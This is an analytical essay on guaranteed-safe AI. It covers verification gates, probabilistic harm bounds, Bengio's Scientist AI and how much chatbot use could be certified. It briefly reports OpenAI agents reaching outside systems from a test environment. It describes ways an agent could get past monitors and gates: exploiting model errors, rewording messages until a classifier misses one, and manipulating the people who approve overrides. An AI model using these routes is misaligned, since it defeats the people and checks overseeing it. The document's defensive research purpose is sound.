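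Suppose an agent sells electricity from a town's battery, which must always hold at least 20 megawatt-hours (MWh). The town uses between 0 and 5 MWh each hour. A backup generator takes two hours to start and then covers the town's entire demand.

The battery holds 42 MWh, and the agent proposes to sell 10 in the next hour. At worst, this leaves 42 − 10 − 5 = 27 MWh, which is above the limit, so a check of the next hour alone would approve the sale. But if the generator had to start after that, the town could use another 10 MWh before the generator was running, which would leave 17 MWh, below the limit. The decision module therefore rejects the sale.

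If the agent proposes to sell 7 MWh instead, the worst case is 30 MWh after one hour and 20 MWh when the generator takes over. The decision module accepts the proposal and stores the plan "sell 7 MWh, then start the generator and keep it running". The agent is due to make a new proposal an hour later. If that proposal is unsafe, late or missing, the decision module carries out the rest of the stored plan.

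Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that this keeps the system safe whatever the advanced and baseline controllers do. The decision module starts with a permanently safe plan. At every step, it either continues with its current plan or replaces it with another that it has shown to be permanently safe. So it always has a safe plan, and every command it carries out comes from one.

A decision module that rejected every proposal would also be safe, but it would be useless. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the advanced controller keeps full control. Its commands must always be recoverable, the baseline controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

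In one simulation, neural networks steering a group of F-16s caused a collision. With the decision module, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart. The result is useful evidence for a gate on a language-model agent, because neither the theorem nor the decision module depends on what kind of program produces the commands.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this architecture to answer the objection that guarantees will hold only for short periods. In the battery example, the decision module looks only a few hours ahead, but the protection lasts as long as the module keeps repeating the check and the model is correct. A short-term guarantee can therefore be enough if the system can move to a safe state when the period ends.

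Mehmood and colleagues give examples of such places. A car can stop at the side of the road, a drone can land, and a group of aircraft can fly in separate circles until people intervene. The method also needs an accurate model of the system. If the town could use 8 MWh in an hour, the plan above would no longer be safe.

Other actions can't be undone. Once criminals have moved a payment through several countries, or someone has released a virus, no controller can restore the earlier state. Designers can sometimes make recovery possible by adding a delay. If a bank holds every large payment for a day and lets the company cancel it, the company can undo an agent's mistaken order as long as someone notices in time. A laboratory could similarly lock finished DNA away until it has passed a second check.

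### How long a guarantee lasts

All of this is relative to the model, so the designers also need to know how the chance of an error in the model grows over time. As in the heater example, a policy proved safe stays safe over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is an upper bound on the chance of an error in the model at each step. If ε is one in a million, the bound is about 0.99 for 10,000 steps and 0.37 for a million.

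These numbers are a reason to use a few well-chosen gates. Suppose an agent makes a million tool calls a year, and 10,000 of them go through a gate. If the company tried to guarantee the outcome of every call with models of this quality, the bound for the year would be 0.37. For the gated calls alone, it would be 0.99, but that figure doesn't cover the other 990,000 calls. Both bounds are pessimistic, because a model can be wrong without anyone being harmed.

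Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could deploy an AI system for a limited time and have it shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Renewing the approval doesn't by itself improve the bound on the probability that the whole deployment is safe. If the operators divide a million steps into 1,000 periods of 1,000 steps, each period is safe with probability at least 0.999, but the bound for all million steps is still 0.37.

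Shorter periods help if they make the model more accurate. Engineers can predict a town's electricity use more accurately for the next three hours than for the next year, and they can compare the model with new measurements before each renewal. If this reduces ε to one in 100 million, the bound for a million steps rises to 0.99.

Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a proof, because it checks whether the model is correct, which the proof has to assume. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's essay, calls such monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He is right that "guarantee" suggests more than a proof about a model can deliver.

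The hardest part is justifying a value for ε. Suppose the model of the battery is wrong only for one unusual combination of charge and temperature, which normally occurs in one hour out of a million. An agent that makes money from the error could cause that combination every week. The bound holds only if the chance of an error is at most ε at every step, *whatever the AI has done so far*. Years of normal operation can't establish this, because they show only how often the error occurs when nobody is looking for it.

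### Refusals and attacks on the gate

If a person can overrule a gate that refuses an urgently needed action, the final decision rests with that person. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that powerful AI will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and that a small group with the power to cause a catastrophe is an attractive target. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro adds that people think too slowly and take in too little information to control complex AI systems. He instead wants "Humans-Define-the-Loop", in which people write the rules in advance and machines apply them.

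A gate that blocks high-consequence actions without a proof works well when the actions can wait, but badly in unforeseen emergencies. If a synthesiser refuses a harmless sequence, the laboratory loses some time, and the biosafety board can approve the sequence next week. During a storm, though, an engineer might need to connect two parts of a grid in a way the rules forbid. If she can't overrule the gate, people may lose their heating, but if she can, anyone who convinces her there is an emergency can get past it. A compromise would be to require several people in different places to agree to an override, and to limit what even they can allow.

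Attackers can also exploit refusals. Tegmark and Omohundro want gates to detect tampering and erase their secret keys, so that a stolen device is useless. In some cases the device would also destroy the dangerous chemicals or biological materials inside. They acknowledge that attackers could deliberately trigger these protections to disable a device. That risk may be acceptable for a nuclear weapon, but an attacker who wants to cut off a water supply could do so by triggering the protection on the water system's controls.

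A proof about a gate also assumes that the installed device matches the one in the proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's point that nobody can easily tell whether a circuit board has a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect. The essay answers that cryptographic methods can tie a certificate to a particular system, but accepts that people must still be able to trust the hardware.

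Even genuine hardware can break the assumptions of a proof about software. Omohundro describes how some programs can flip bits in common memory chips just by reading the memory in certain patterns. He suggests that AI could write programs with a proof that they never use these patterns, but designers can extend proofs this way only to weaknesses they have thought of.

### Harm that no gate detects

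An agent may be able to do great damage without taking any action that requires a proof. For example, it could write 1,000 convincing posts and emails claiming that a bank is about to fail. If customers believe them and withdraw their savings, the bank may fail. Each message is ordinary, and the customers choose to withdraw their own money. A limit on the agent's spending wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't spend anything.

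The company could add a gate for mass communication, such as a limit of 100 messages a day. But the limit would also stop useful work, and a single message to the right journalist could have the same effect as many messages. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that media platforms require a "proof of humanness" so that large numbers of bots can't manipulate people. This would limit the number of fake accounts, but a real person with a valid proof could still post whatever an AI has written.

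In general, a gate works well if a kind of harm requires one particular device, such as a DNA synthesiser or a missile. It can't protect a person's reputation or the public's trust in a bank, because people can damage these in many ways without special equipment.

An agent could also persuade a person to act on its behalf. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, AI obtained larger donations than professional fundraisers did, so this is a realistic concern. A gate on the device protects against this much better than a monitor on the agent. If an agent convinces the company's finance director to make a large payment herself, a monitor on the agent's tool calls won't stop the payment, but the bank's payment system will still require a proof from her.

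The protection fails if the persuaded person also controls the evidence. The finance director may be able to sign the order and get a colleague to sign the delivery note, which gives the payment a valid certificate. An AI could likewise persuade a member of the biosafety board to approve a dangerous sequence with a plausible but false argument that it is harmless. The company can make this harder by requiring signatures from people who don't work together, though the certificate still wouldn't prove that they had good reasons to sign.

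One commenter under Ammann's essay proposes limiting how much information a powerful AI can give people. If nobody can be manipulated with fewer than *N* bits, a gate could count the bits and keep the AI's output below that number. The commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for *N*. A convincing value would also have to be very small, since "Your daughter has had an accident" takes only 33 characters and could be enough to manipulate a parent. An AI that answers yes or no to formal questions could work within such a limit, but an assistant that writes emails would exceed it in its first sentence.

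## Learned world models for open-ended settings

A gate on a device can't stop an agent from starting a bank run with ordinary messages. A verifier would need a model of how people respond to such messages in order to judge them, and experts can't write one by hand for every subject an assistant might discuss. Machine learning could produce the model, either as a program that people can read or as a trained system that directly estimates how likely an action is to cause harm.

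### Programs that people can audit

A probabilistic program makes some of its choices at random, with stated probabilities. Suppose an assistant wants to tell a patient "You can halve the dose", and a language model writes this short program to predict what follows:

1. The reader halves the dose with probability 0.95, carries on as before with probability 0.04, and stops completely with probability 0.01.
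2. The probability of a stroke within a year is 0.002 after halving, 0.001 after carrying on, and 0.05 after stopping.

The total risk is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.04 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.24%. A doctor who reads the program might object that about 10% of patients would stop, not 1%. If the extra 9% come from those who would have halved the dose, the risk rises to about 0.68%. The doctor can make this correction because the assumption is on its own line in the program.

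A program this short is easy to read but crude. How someone reacts to advice may depend on her age, how frightened she is, what her doctor told her last week, and much else. Twenty such yes-or-no facts produce over a million kinds of reader, too many for anyone to check a separate probability for each. The programmer has to simplify, for instance by assuming that fear has the same effect at every age, which may be false. A neural network trained on millions of conversations might learn how these facts combine, but the doctor couldn't correct it line by line, so more accurate models of people tend to be harder to audit.

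### A cautious bound over many theories

A language model could also write many programs that fit the available data about equally well but give different estimates of the danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the risk when nobody knows which description of the world is right. It compares the problem to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote fails if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Following the most pessimistic member is safe, but that member's theory may be much less plausible than the others.

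Bayes' rule measures plausibility. Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ), and the data *D* change it to a posterior weight:

P(τ | *D*) ∝ P(τ) · P(*D* | τ)

Theories that made the data probable gain weight at the expense of the others. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for every action the agent might propose. Here are three theories about readers who receive the message "You can halve the dose":

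| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers follow the advice exactly | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Some forget and take extra tablets | 0.08 | 2% | 0.0016 |
| Many take it as permission to stop | 0.02 | 40% | 0.0080 |

Suppose the guard blocks any action with a risk above 5%. The average risk, weighted by plausibility, is 1.05% (the sum of the last column), so a guard that uses the average allows the message.

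The cautious guard uses the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories. It ranks the theories by weight and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. With α = 0.01, all three theories are plausible, the bound is 40%, and the guard blocks the message. With α = 0.05, the third theory is excluded because its weight of 0.02 is less than 0.05. The bound falls to 2%, and the guard allows the message.

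Bengio and colleagues prove when this bound can be trusted. Let τ* be the true theory and δ the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | action, τ*, *D*) ≤ the maximum of P(harm | action, τ, *D*) over the plausible theories τ

for every action and at every time. The proof has three steps:

1. As data come in, the expected value of 1/P(τ* | *D*) never rises. It follows that the true theory's weight has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior.
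2. If it never does, its weight always exceeds α. The combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always counts as plausible.
3. The maximum is therefore at least as high as the true theory's own probability of harm.

If the three theories in the table each had a prior of 1/3, the guarantee would hold with a probability of almost 97% for α = 0.01 and almost 85% for α = 0.05.

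This result holds even when the data depend on what the agent has done so far. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues show that a simpler rule works once there is enough data. The guard takes the theory with the largest value in the last column and uses that theory's probability of harm, which is again 40%. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

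Both results assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has positive prior weight. Someone also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true, and therefore without knowing P(τ*). The theorem is about exact posterior weights, but a real system would have to approximate them with a neural network, and an agent might learn to exploit the errors. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

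### The exploding bandit

The same paper tests the guards on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features count towards the reward. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a separate theory. A lever's reward is the number of its features that count, plus random noise. If the reward goes above a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so an agent that pursues high rewards also risks an explosion. Each guard ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

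With α close to 0, the cautious guard rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guard that used the average, but sometimes allowed more explosions and earned less reward. With large values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions, which had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

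This result is discouraging given how favourable the conditions were. The true theory was certain to be among the candidates, and harm had an exact definition. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The guard rejected almost everything when α was near zero, so the bound can be correct and still leave the agent with very little it is allowed to do.

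Even a guard that used the true theory failed often when it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. A payment system therefore needs a limit on the running total, even if it also limits each action.

### More theories, more caution

Adding a plausible theory can raise the maximum but never lower it. Suppose each theory has an independent 1% chance of flagging a given harmless message. The message is then blocked 3% of the time with three plausible theories, 63% of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000.

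Adding theories also requires a lower α, because the prior weight is divided among more of them. If each combination of 20 yes-or-no habits that readers might have gets its own theory, there are about a million theories. With equal priors and 95% confidence, any one theory can then block a message until that theory's weight falls below about one in 21 million.

Data can remove some of these theories quickly. Suppose a theory predicts that 2% of readers misunderstand a certain warning, when in fact none do. Each reader who understands the warning multiplies this theory's weight, relative to the true theory's, by 0.98. After about 835 such readers, that relative weight is below one in 21 million.

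No amount of data can rule out a theory that agrees with the true one about every message so far and predicts disaster only for the next, so the two theories' relative weights never change. An assistant that writes new sentences constantly meets cases where such theories disagree, and only the prior can make the alarming ones implausible. If the prior gives every exception a substantial weight, the guard must again allow for a reader who might do anything, and it blocks every message. A prior that favours simple theories helps, since "readers treat this warning like the others" is simpler than a list of exceptions. But Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could show the agent which behaviour is safe.

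### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger design, the Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). LawZero, a Montreal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing it. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing commercial models.

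The central component is a neural network called the Predictor. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability 0.05. It is meant to be non-agentic, meaning that it doesn't choose its answers to bring about a particular outcome.

The Predictor's training data record most text as something a particular source said, not as a fact. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives the example of someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claim. The Predictor would instead learn that many people wrote it, and would have to infer from all the evidence whether it is true. The data record measurements, proofs and the results of computations directly as facts.

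To act as a guard, the Predictor estimates the probability of harm twice, once on the assumption that the system releases an answer and once on the assumption that it withholds it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have the system release the answer only if

logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold) < threshold

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55% but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

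This rule measures relative increases in risk. Raising the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds 4.6 to the logit, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the guard would block the smaller absolute increase and allow the larger one. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. For example, the patient with an allergic reaction needs to be told to stop her medicine.

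The rule also uses the average over theories, not the maximum over the plausible ones. If the patient in the table had a 1% risk without the message and an average risk of 1.05% with it, the message would add only 0.05 to the logit. The new guard would probably allow a message that the 2024 bound blocks. This makes the guard more useful, but it no longer protects against an unlikely theory that turns out to be true.

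### The safety theorem

The 2026 paper replaces this protection with an argument about training. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guard would raise the logit of a specified harm by more than a set limit. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most

*C* · *R*

If a huge number of networks with random weights are grouped by how far their predictions are from the ideal ones, *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. The proof adds up the groups, so the result is useful only if both *R* and *C* are small.

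Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. The guard would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

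Independence makes an enormous difference here. Suppose 1% of Predictors share an inability to recognise a certain style of manipulation. A chatbot that uses this style could get all 10,000 messages past any of them, so the proportion of Predictors that miss every message would be 1% instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Shared flaws like this seem likely in a system that applies the same network to every message.

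The argument that *C* is small relies on what LawZero calls consequence invariance. This condition allows training to reward the Predictor for matching a fixed dataset, but never for what happens after someone uses its answers. Training then does not directly favour dangerous Predictors, although it could still favour them by accident.

Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly. Testers could refute a small value of *R* by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar accuracy, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it. The paper reports no experiments. It also measures danger against the ideal Bayesian prediction from the available data, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count as a danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

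### Learned words in a formal rule

A specification can also contain learned parts. Take the rule that an assistant may encourage someone to stop a prescribed medicine only if her doctor has agreed:

encourages stopping → doctor agreed

The arrow in the rule has an exact meaning, but "encourages stopping" does not. A developer could train a classifier to decide whether a message encourages stopping. A solver can then prove that the system follows the rule *as the classifier applies it*. If the classifier misses one in 100 messages that encourage stopping, the system will release those messages despite the proof. If the misses were independent, an agent that tried 300 wordings would have about a 95% chance of finding one that gets through.

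Irrelevant context may also change the output of classifiers built on language models. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) kept a sentence fixed and added context that should have made no difference. In 19–52% of the pairs of test sentences, depending on the model, the analysis could not remove the outputs' dependence on context. The tests concerned stereotypes, so the figures don't measure how often a harm classifier would fail, but they are a reason to test one in long conversations as well as on single sentences.

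Bengio's approach allows the specification to be written in ordinary language. The system would spread its posterior weight over several interpretations of "harm", such as physical injury alone or injury and distress, instead of choosing one. Under the 2024 bound, an interpretation counts as part of a theory, so the guard blocks more actions when more interpretations remain plausible.

Some interpretations are hard to tell apart even with perfect records. Suppose "harm" means that someone gets hurt under one theory, and that someone *records* an injury under another. The two theories make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so the data can't favour either. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories stay in the plausible set until the records first fail. If tampering with the records is also harm under the correct theory, the guard has a chance to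 block the first attempt.

### What counts as a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much assurance they could provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks just above having no explicit world model. A learned generator of causal models ranks higher, and causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher still.

If a black-box simulator runs a million times without producing harm, one can calculate a precise limit on how often the *simulator* produces harm. But guaranteed-safe AI also requires the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and nobody can check this for a network whose assumptions are unreadable. For example, if the simulator never learned that patients sometimes stop taking their medicine, more runs will make its estimate of harm more precise but won't correct the error caused by that omission.

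The 2024 bound is a better candidate because, under a stated condition, the real risk exceeds the computed risk with probability at most δ. Bengio and colleagues note that the guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind may be probabilistic and may hold only in the limit of unlimited data. A neural network that approximates the bound would qualify only if someone also bounded its error. A learned predicate likewise needs a bound on the classifier's error, because otherwise the proof covers only the classifier's output.

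### Predictors of people as powerful AI systems

A system that accurately predicts how people respond to messages would itself be a powerful and opaque AI. In a few minutes, someone could write a program that uses it to estimate how likely each of 1,000 email drafts is to make a pensioner hand over her savings, then sends the one most likely to work.

Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the Scientist AI and prevent users from asking how people or other agents behave. These restrictions might work for a public website, but a thief who copied the network could avoid them. The guard has to predict how a reader will react to an answer, so the stolen network would still be able to predict people's behavior. Bengio and colleagues place deliberate misuse outside the scope of their argument.

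One concern is that the Predictor might develop goals of its own. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who is rewarded for accurate predictions, and who could predict that his team will lose and then play badly. A Predictor rewarded for being right about a bank might likewise predict its failure and thereby cause a run. Consequence invariance removes the reward for making a forecast come true, because the training data are fixed before the Predictor makes any forecast that could affect them.

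The system still has to account for its own influence, so it queries the Predictor for the probability that the bank will fail *if* the system publishes a given forecast. The Predictor might return 2% if the system publishes 2%, and 90% if it publishes 90%, so either forecast would be accurate. Separate code, which people can inspect, chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

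To make the Predictor less opaque, Bengio and colleagues add an Explainer, a second model that proposes statements relevant to a question. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system combines these probabilities into its answer. For the message about the dose, one statement might be "The reader will take this as permission to stop". A doctor could then dispute its probability, much as she could correct a line in the short program. However, the network may contain information that such statements can't express, so an auditor who checks the stated reasons can't be sure that they are the only ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved this problem.

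*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The published case for the design gives good reasons to expect fewer hidden goals from this kind of training than from rewarding a model for pleasing its users, but much weaker reasons to expect accurate predictions about individual readers. A Predictor with no hidden goals can still estimate that 1% of patients will stop taking their medicine when the true figure is 10%.

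## How much general-purpose use the guarantees cover

An AI can prove that its program sorts a list correctly, but nobody can yet prove that a reader will be better off for following medical advice. How much everyday use the guarantees could cover therefore depends on what people ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish statistics on how people use their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude.

### Counting messages

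For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used a language model to sort about 1.1 million messages into 24 categories. Between May 2024 and June 2025, programming made up 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%. How-to advice made up 8.5%, more than the other three combined.

Newer figures use broader categories. For September 2026, Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) gives 28.1% for practical guidance (including how-to advice and tutoring), 21.4% for writing and 20.2% for seeking information. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) gives 4.6% for coding help, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives 7.8% for images and other media.

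The table sorts these uses by how they affect the world. A use counts as certifiable if someone could in principle prove that the output does what the user asked for, such as proving that a program meets its specification. Proofs about an answer's form or topic don't count, and neither do error rates averaged over many questions. The last column is roughly estimated from the published shares, and the figures for how-to advice, mathematics and data analysis come from the older study.

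| Route | Uses | Share of messages | Certifiable at most (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for a reader | Writing, information, tutoring and other guidance | 61% | 0% |
| Plan | How-to advice | 9% | 9% |
| Code and calculation | Coding help, mathematics, data analysis | 8% | 8% |
| Images and other media | Making, finding and analysing them | 8% | 0% |
| Tool call | No separate category | Unknown | Unknown |
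| Everything else | Small talk, role play, unclear messages | 14% | 0% |

The total is 17% of messages, or about one in six. This is generous, because it treats every how-to question as a request for a plan that a validator could check. Such a check requires a formal model of the situation, which few people have when they ask, for example, how to get a toddler to sleep. Without how-to advice, the limit falls to 8%.

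The zero for text is slightly too low because some tutoring is in mathematics, where an answer can come with a proof. A company can also formalise its refund policy and check answers against it, but this suits the company's own chatbot better than a general-purpose assistant. The shares are also uncertain. For June 2025, Search Engine Journal found that seeking information had an 18.3% share in OpenAI's newer data, compared with about 24% in the original study, although both used the same instructions to classify messages.

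The share of certifiable messages is probably far below 8%, mainly because most people who ask for code don't supply a specification. Many don't want a program at all. In the work-related technical messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified, users asked for information or advice, such as how to debug code, as often as they asked for output. If users ask for output in half of the 8%, and one in ten of those requests includes a specification that somebody has checked, then 0.4% of messages could carry a meaningful certificate. The one in ten is a guess, because the published categories don't record whether a request includes a specification.

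Specifications seem to be missing partly because users leave decisions to the assistant. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to rate how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude decides least in calculations and translations, and apps, websites and games are among the outputs where it decides most. Someone who asks for a website for her bakery hasn't specified the website, and she may not know what she wants until she sees it. Translations leave fewer decisions open, but they also lack a specification, because nobody has a formal definition of a good translation.

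Claude's users ask for code more often than ChatGPT's do. In Anthropic's sample, code and technical work made up about a sixth of conversations. Conversational outputs such as explanations made up about a third, as did written deliverables such as reports. Guarantees for code alone would therefore cover at most about 17% of Claude's conversations, not counting any plans.

### Work that the chat statistics leave out

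These figures cover the products where proofs help least. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and OpenAI says the data probably underrepresent technical use as a result. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Anthropic's breakdown also excludes its coding agent, Claude Code.

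Counting messages also gives "thanks" the same weight as a request that takes an agent all day. One alternative is to count the tokens that a model produces. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that in June 2026, Codex accounted for 16.5% of the tokens that individuals generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. The share was 63.3% for organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff.

If all of Codex's output were certifiable code, the limit for organisations would therefore be above 60%, but some of its output is not code. The Next Web (2026) reports that about 20% of Codex's five million weekly users are not developers, and OpenAI has connected Codex to 62 business applications. Even a software developer's agent writes explanations and reports, and it usually starts from an informal request.

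A much larger share of use could have a weaker guarantee. If a policy monitor checks everything an agent does, every action would be guaranteed to stay within the agent's permissions, whether the agent is writing a novel or paying a bill. Most of its work would still have no guarantee of being done properly.

### Counting by consequence

Coverage by number may also be a poor guide to how much harm the guarantees could prevent. Suppose use *i* makes up a share *sᵢ* of all uses and has an expected harm of *hᵢ*, and let *cᵢ* be 1 if it carries a certificate and 0 if it doesn't. Then

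coverage by number = Σ *sᵢcᵢ*

coverage by stakes = Σ *sᵢhᵢcᵢ* / Σ *sᵢhᵢ*

Suppose the biotechnology company's agent sends 10,000 emails for every DNA order, and only the order needs a certificate. Coverage by number is about 0.01%. If an unchecked order has 100,000 times the expected harm of an email, coverage by stakes is 100,000/110,000, or about 91%. If the ratio is only 1,000, coverage by stakes falls to 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. Both estimates of coverage by stakes assume that the certificate removes all the harm from the order, which it wouldn't if the biosafety board had approved the wrong sequence.

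The evidence for the two measures is very unequal. Classifiers have sorted millions of messages by topic, but these statistics don't record what happened afterwards. Nobody has measured how often a DNA order or a payment by an AI agent leads to disaster, so the weights have to come from threat modelling.

Economic value is a poor substitute. Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations generally use more tokens, but pharmacists are an exception. They earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A two-line answer about a dose can do more damage than a long statistical report, but weighting by tokens would give it almost no weight.

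Some of the text that the guarantees don't cover matters to people's welfare. Personal use of Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more requests for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Harm from these conversations would be spread over many people, and certificates on payments and laboratory equipment wouldn't reduce it.

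Uses that hardly appear in the statistics can also cause severe harm. When OpenAI's agents reached outside systems from a test environment, as described earlier, they were not answering ChatGPT users' questions. That incident supports giving rare uses a lot of weight, but one incident can't establish how much, or whether the weight belongs on uses that a certificate could cover. If the greatest danger is an agent that manipulates the public with ordinary messages, the guarantees could cover an even smaller share of the stakes than of the number of uses.

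### Many narrow applications

Ammann concedes that chatbots are a poor fit for guaranteed-safe AI. She argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach is best suited to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. Her examples are managing and controlling electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development processes. She thinks there are more such domains than one might expect.

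In a chaotic system, small initial differences grow rapidly, so even a loose bound on error soon becomes useless. If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.1 degrees and the possible error in a forecast doubles every day, after a week the forecast is accurate only to within 12.8 degrees. If another system's error stays below 2 degrees however long it runs, a verifier can plan around that error.

Even in a suitable domain, the model can be crude. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. That was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she points out that the approximation had no certified limit on its error. This is tolerable in table tennis, where an occasional modelling error loses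 a point, but a similar error in a grid controller may cause a blackout.

She also limits how capable the AI may be. The approach is meant for systems that could greatly help criminals or terrorists cause large-scale harm, but couldn't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This limit makes sense because a world model built from known science could miss an effect that only the AI had discovered.

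Each application would be narrow, but the same workflow would produce applications in many domains. AI assistants would suggest parts of a world model, propose changes and look for surprising consequences that reveal a mistake. Human experts would decide what goes into the model and keep it readable. Ammann doesn't want AI to do all the modelling, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could then introduce errors that nobody noticed. If the workflow were fast enough, a team that had finished modelling a water supply could move on to a railway, and the guarantees would cover more and more domains.

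This kind of generality is very different from an assistant's. A railway model can cover every train on the network, but it can't help someone write a difficult email to her sister. Work with ChatGPT is also becoming more varied. OpenAI sorts work messages into 165 activities, and Search Engine Journal reports that the ten most common made up 51.1% of each country's messages on average in the third quarter of 2026, down from 56.0% in early 2025. A workflow that covered one activity at a time would have to cover an ever longer list. Many of these activities, such as "getting information", don't correspond to a domain that scientists could model.

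Ammann's examples would therefore add little to the 17% in the table even if all of them succeeded, because someone who controls a grid with a verified AI system isn't replacing a conversation with ChatGPT. It is fairer to judge her programme by how much valuable or dangerous activity it makes safe, although nobody has a figure for that either. One commenter under her essay asks what fraction of economically valuable work people could do with AI if they restricted it to tasks with provably correct and unique solutions, but nobody in the discussion offers an estimate.

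### Competition from unverified systems

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of generally capable AI. He doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, though he is happy to use such software where it does. He argues that people will still want to use machine learning for everything else, and that somebody has to deal with the risks of doing so.

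Usage data support his view. Writing, information and guidance make up about 70% of ChatGPT messages, and no hand-written program comes close to a language model at these tasks. If a company offered only outputs with proofs, its customers would lose most of what they use an assistant for and could easily go elsewhere.

His objection has less force against a gate that leaves the AI in place and checks its outputs. A bank can demand proofs for large payments without anyone giving up language models. The gate may still put the bank at a disadvantage if it delays or refuses legitimate payments. A company will accept a loss of usefulness like the one in the tests of information-flow rules more readily for payments than for email. It will accept the loss more readily still if its competitors have to accept it too.

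### From tools to agents

Hatfield-Dodds's other objection concerns the idea of building AI only as a tool, which answers questions but takes no actions. He calls this unstable, because anyone can turn the tool into an agent:

1. Someone asks the tool which action would be best, and tells it to express the answer as commands for a robot.
2. A short program sends the commands to the robot.
3. The program returns the robot's observations to the tool and repeats the process.

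The program is a loop that a beginner could write. It makes no difference whether the developer trained the tool to act as an agent or whether the tool has goals of its own.

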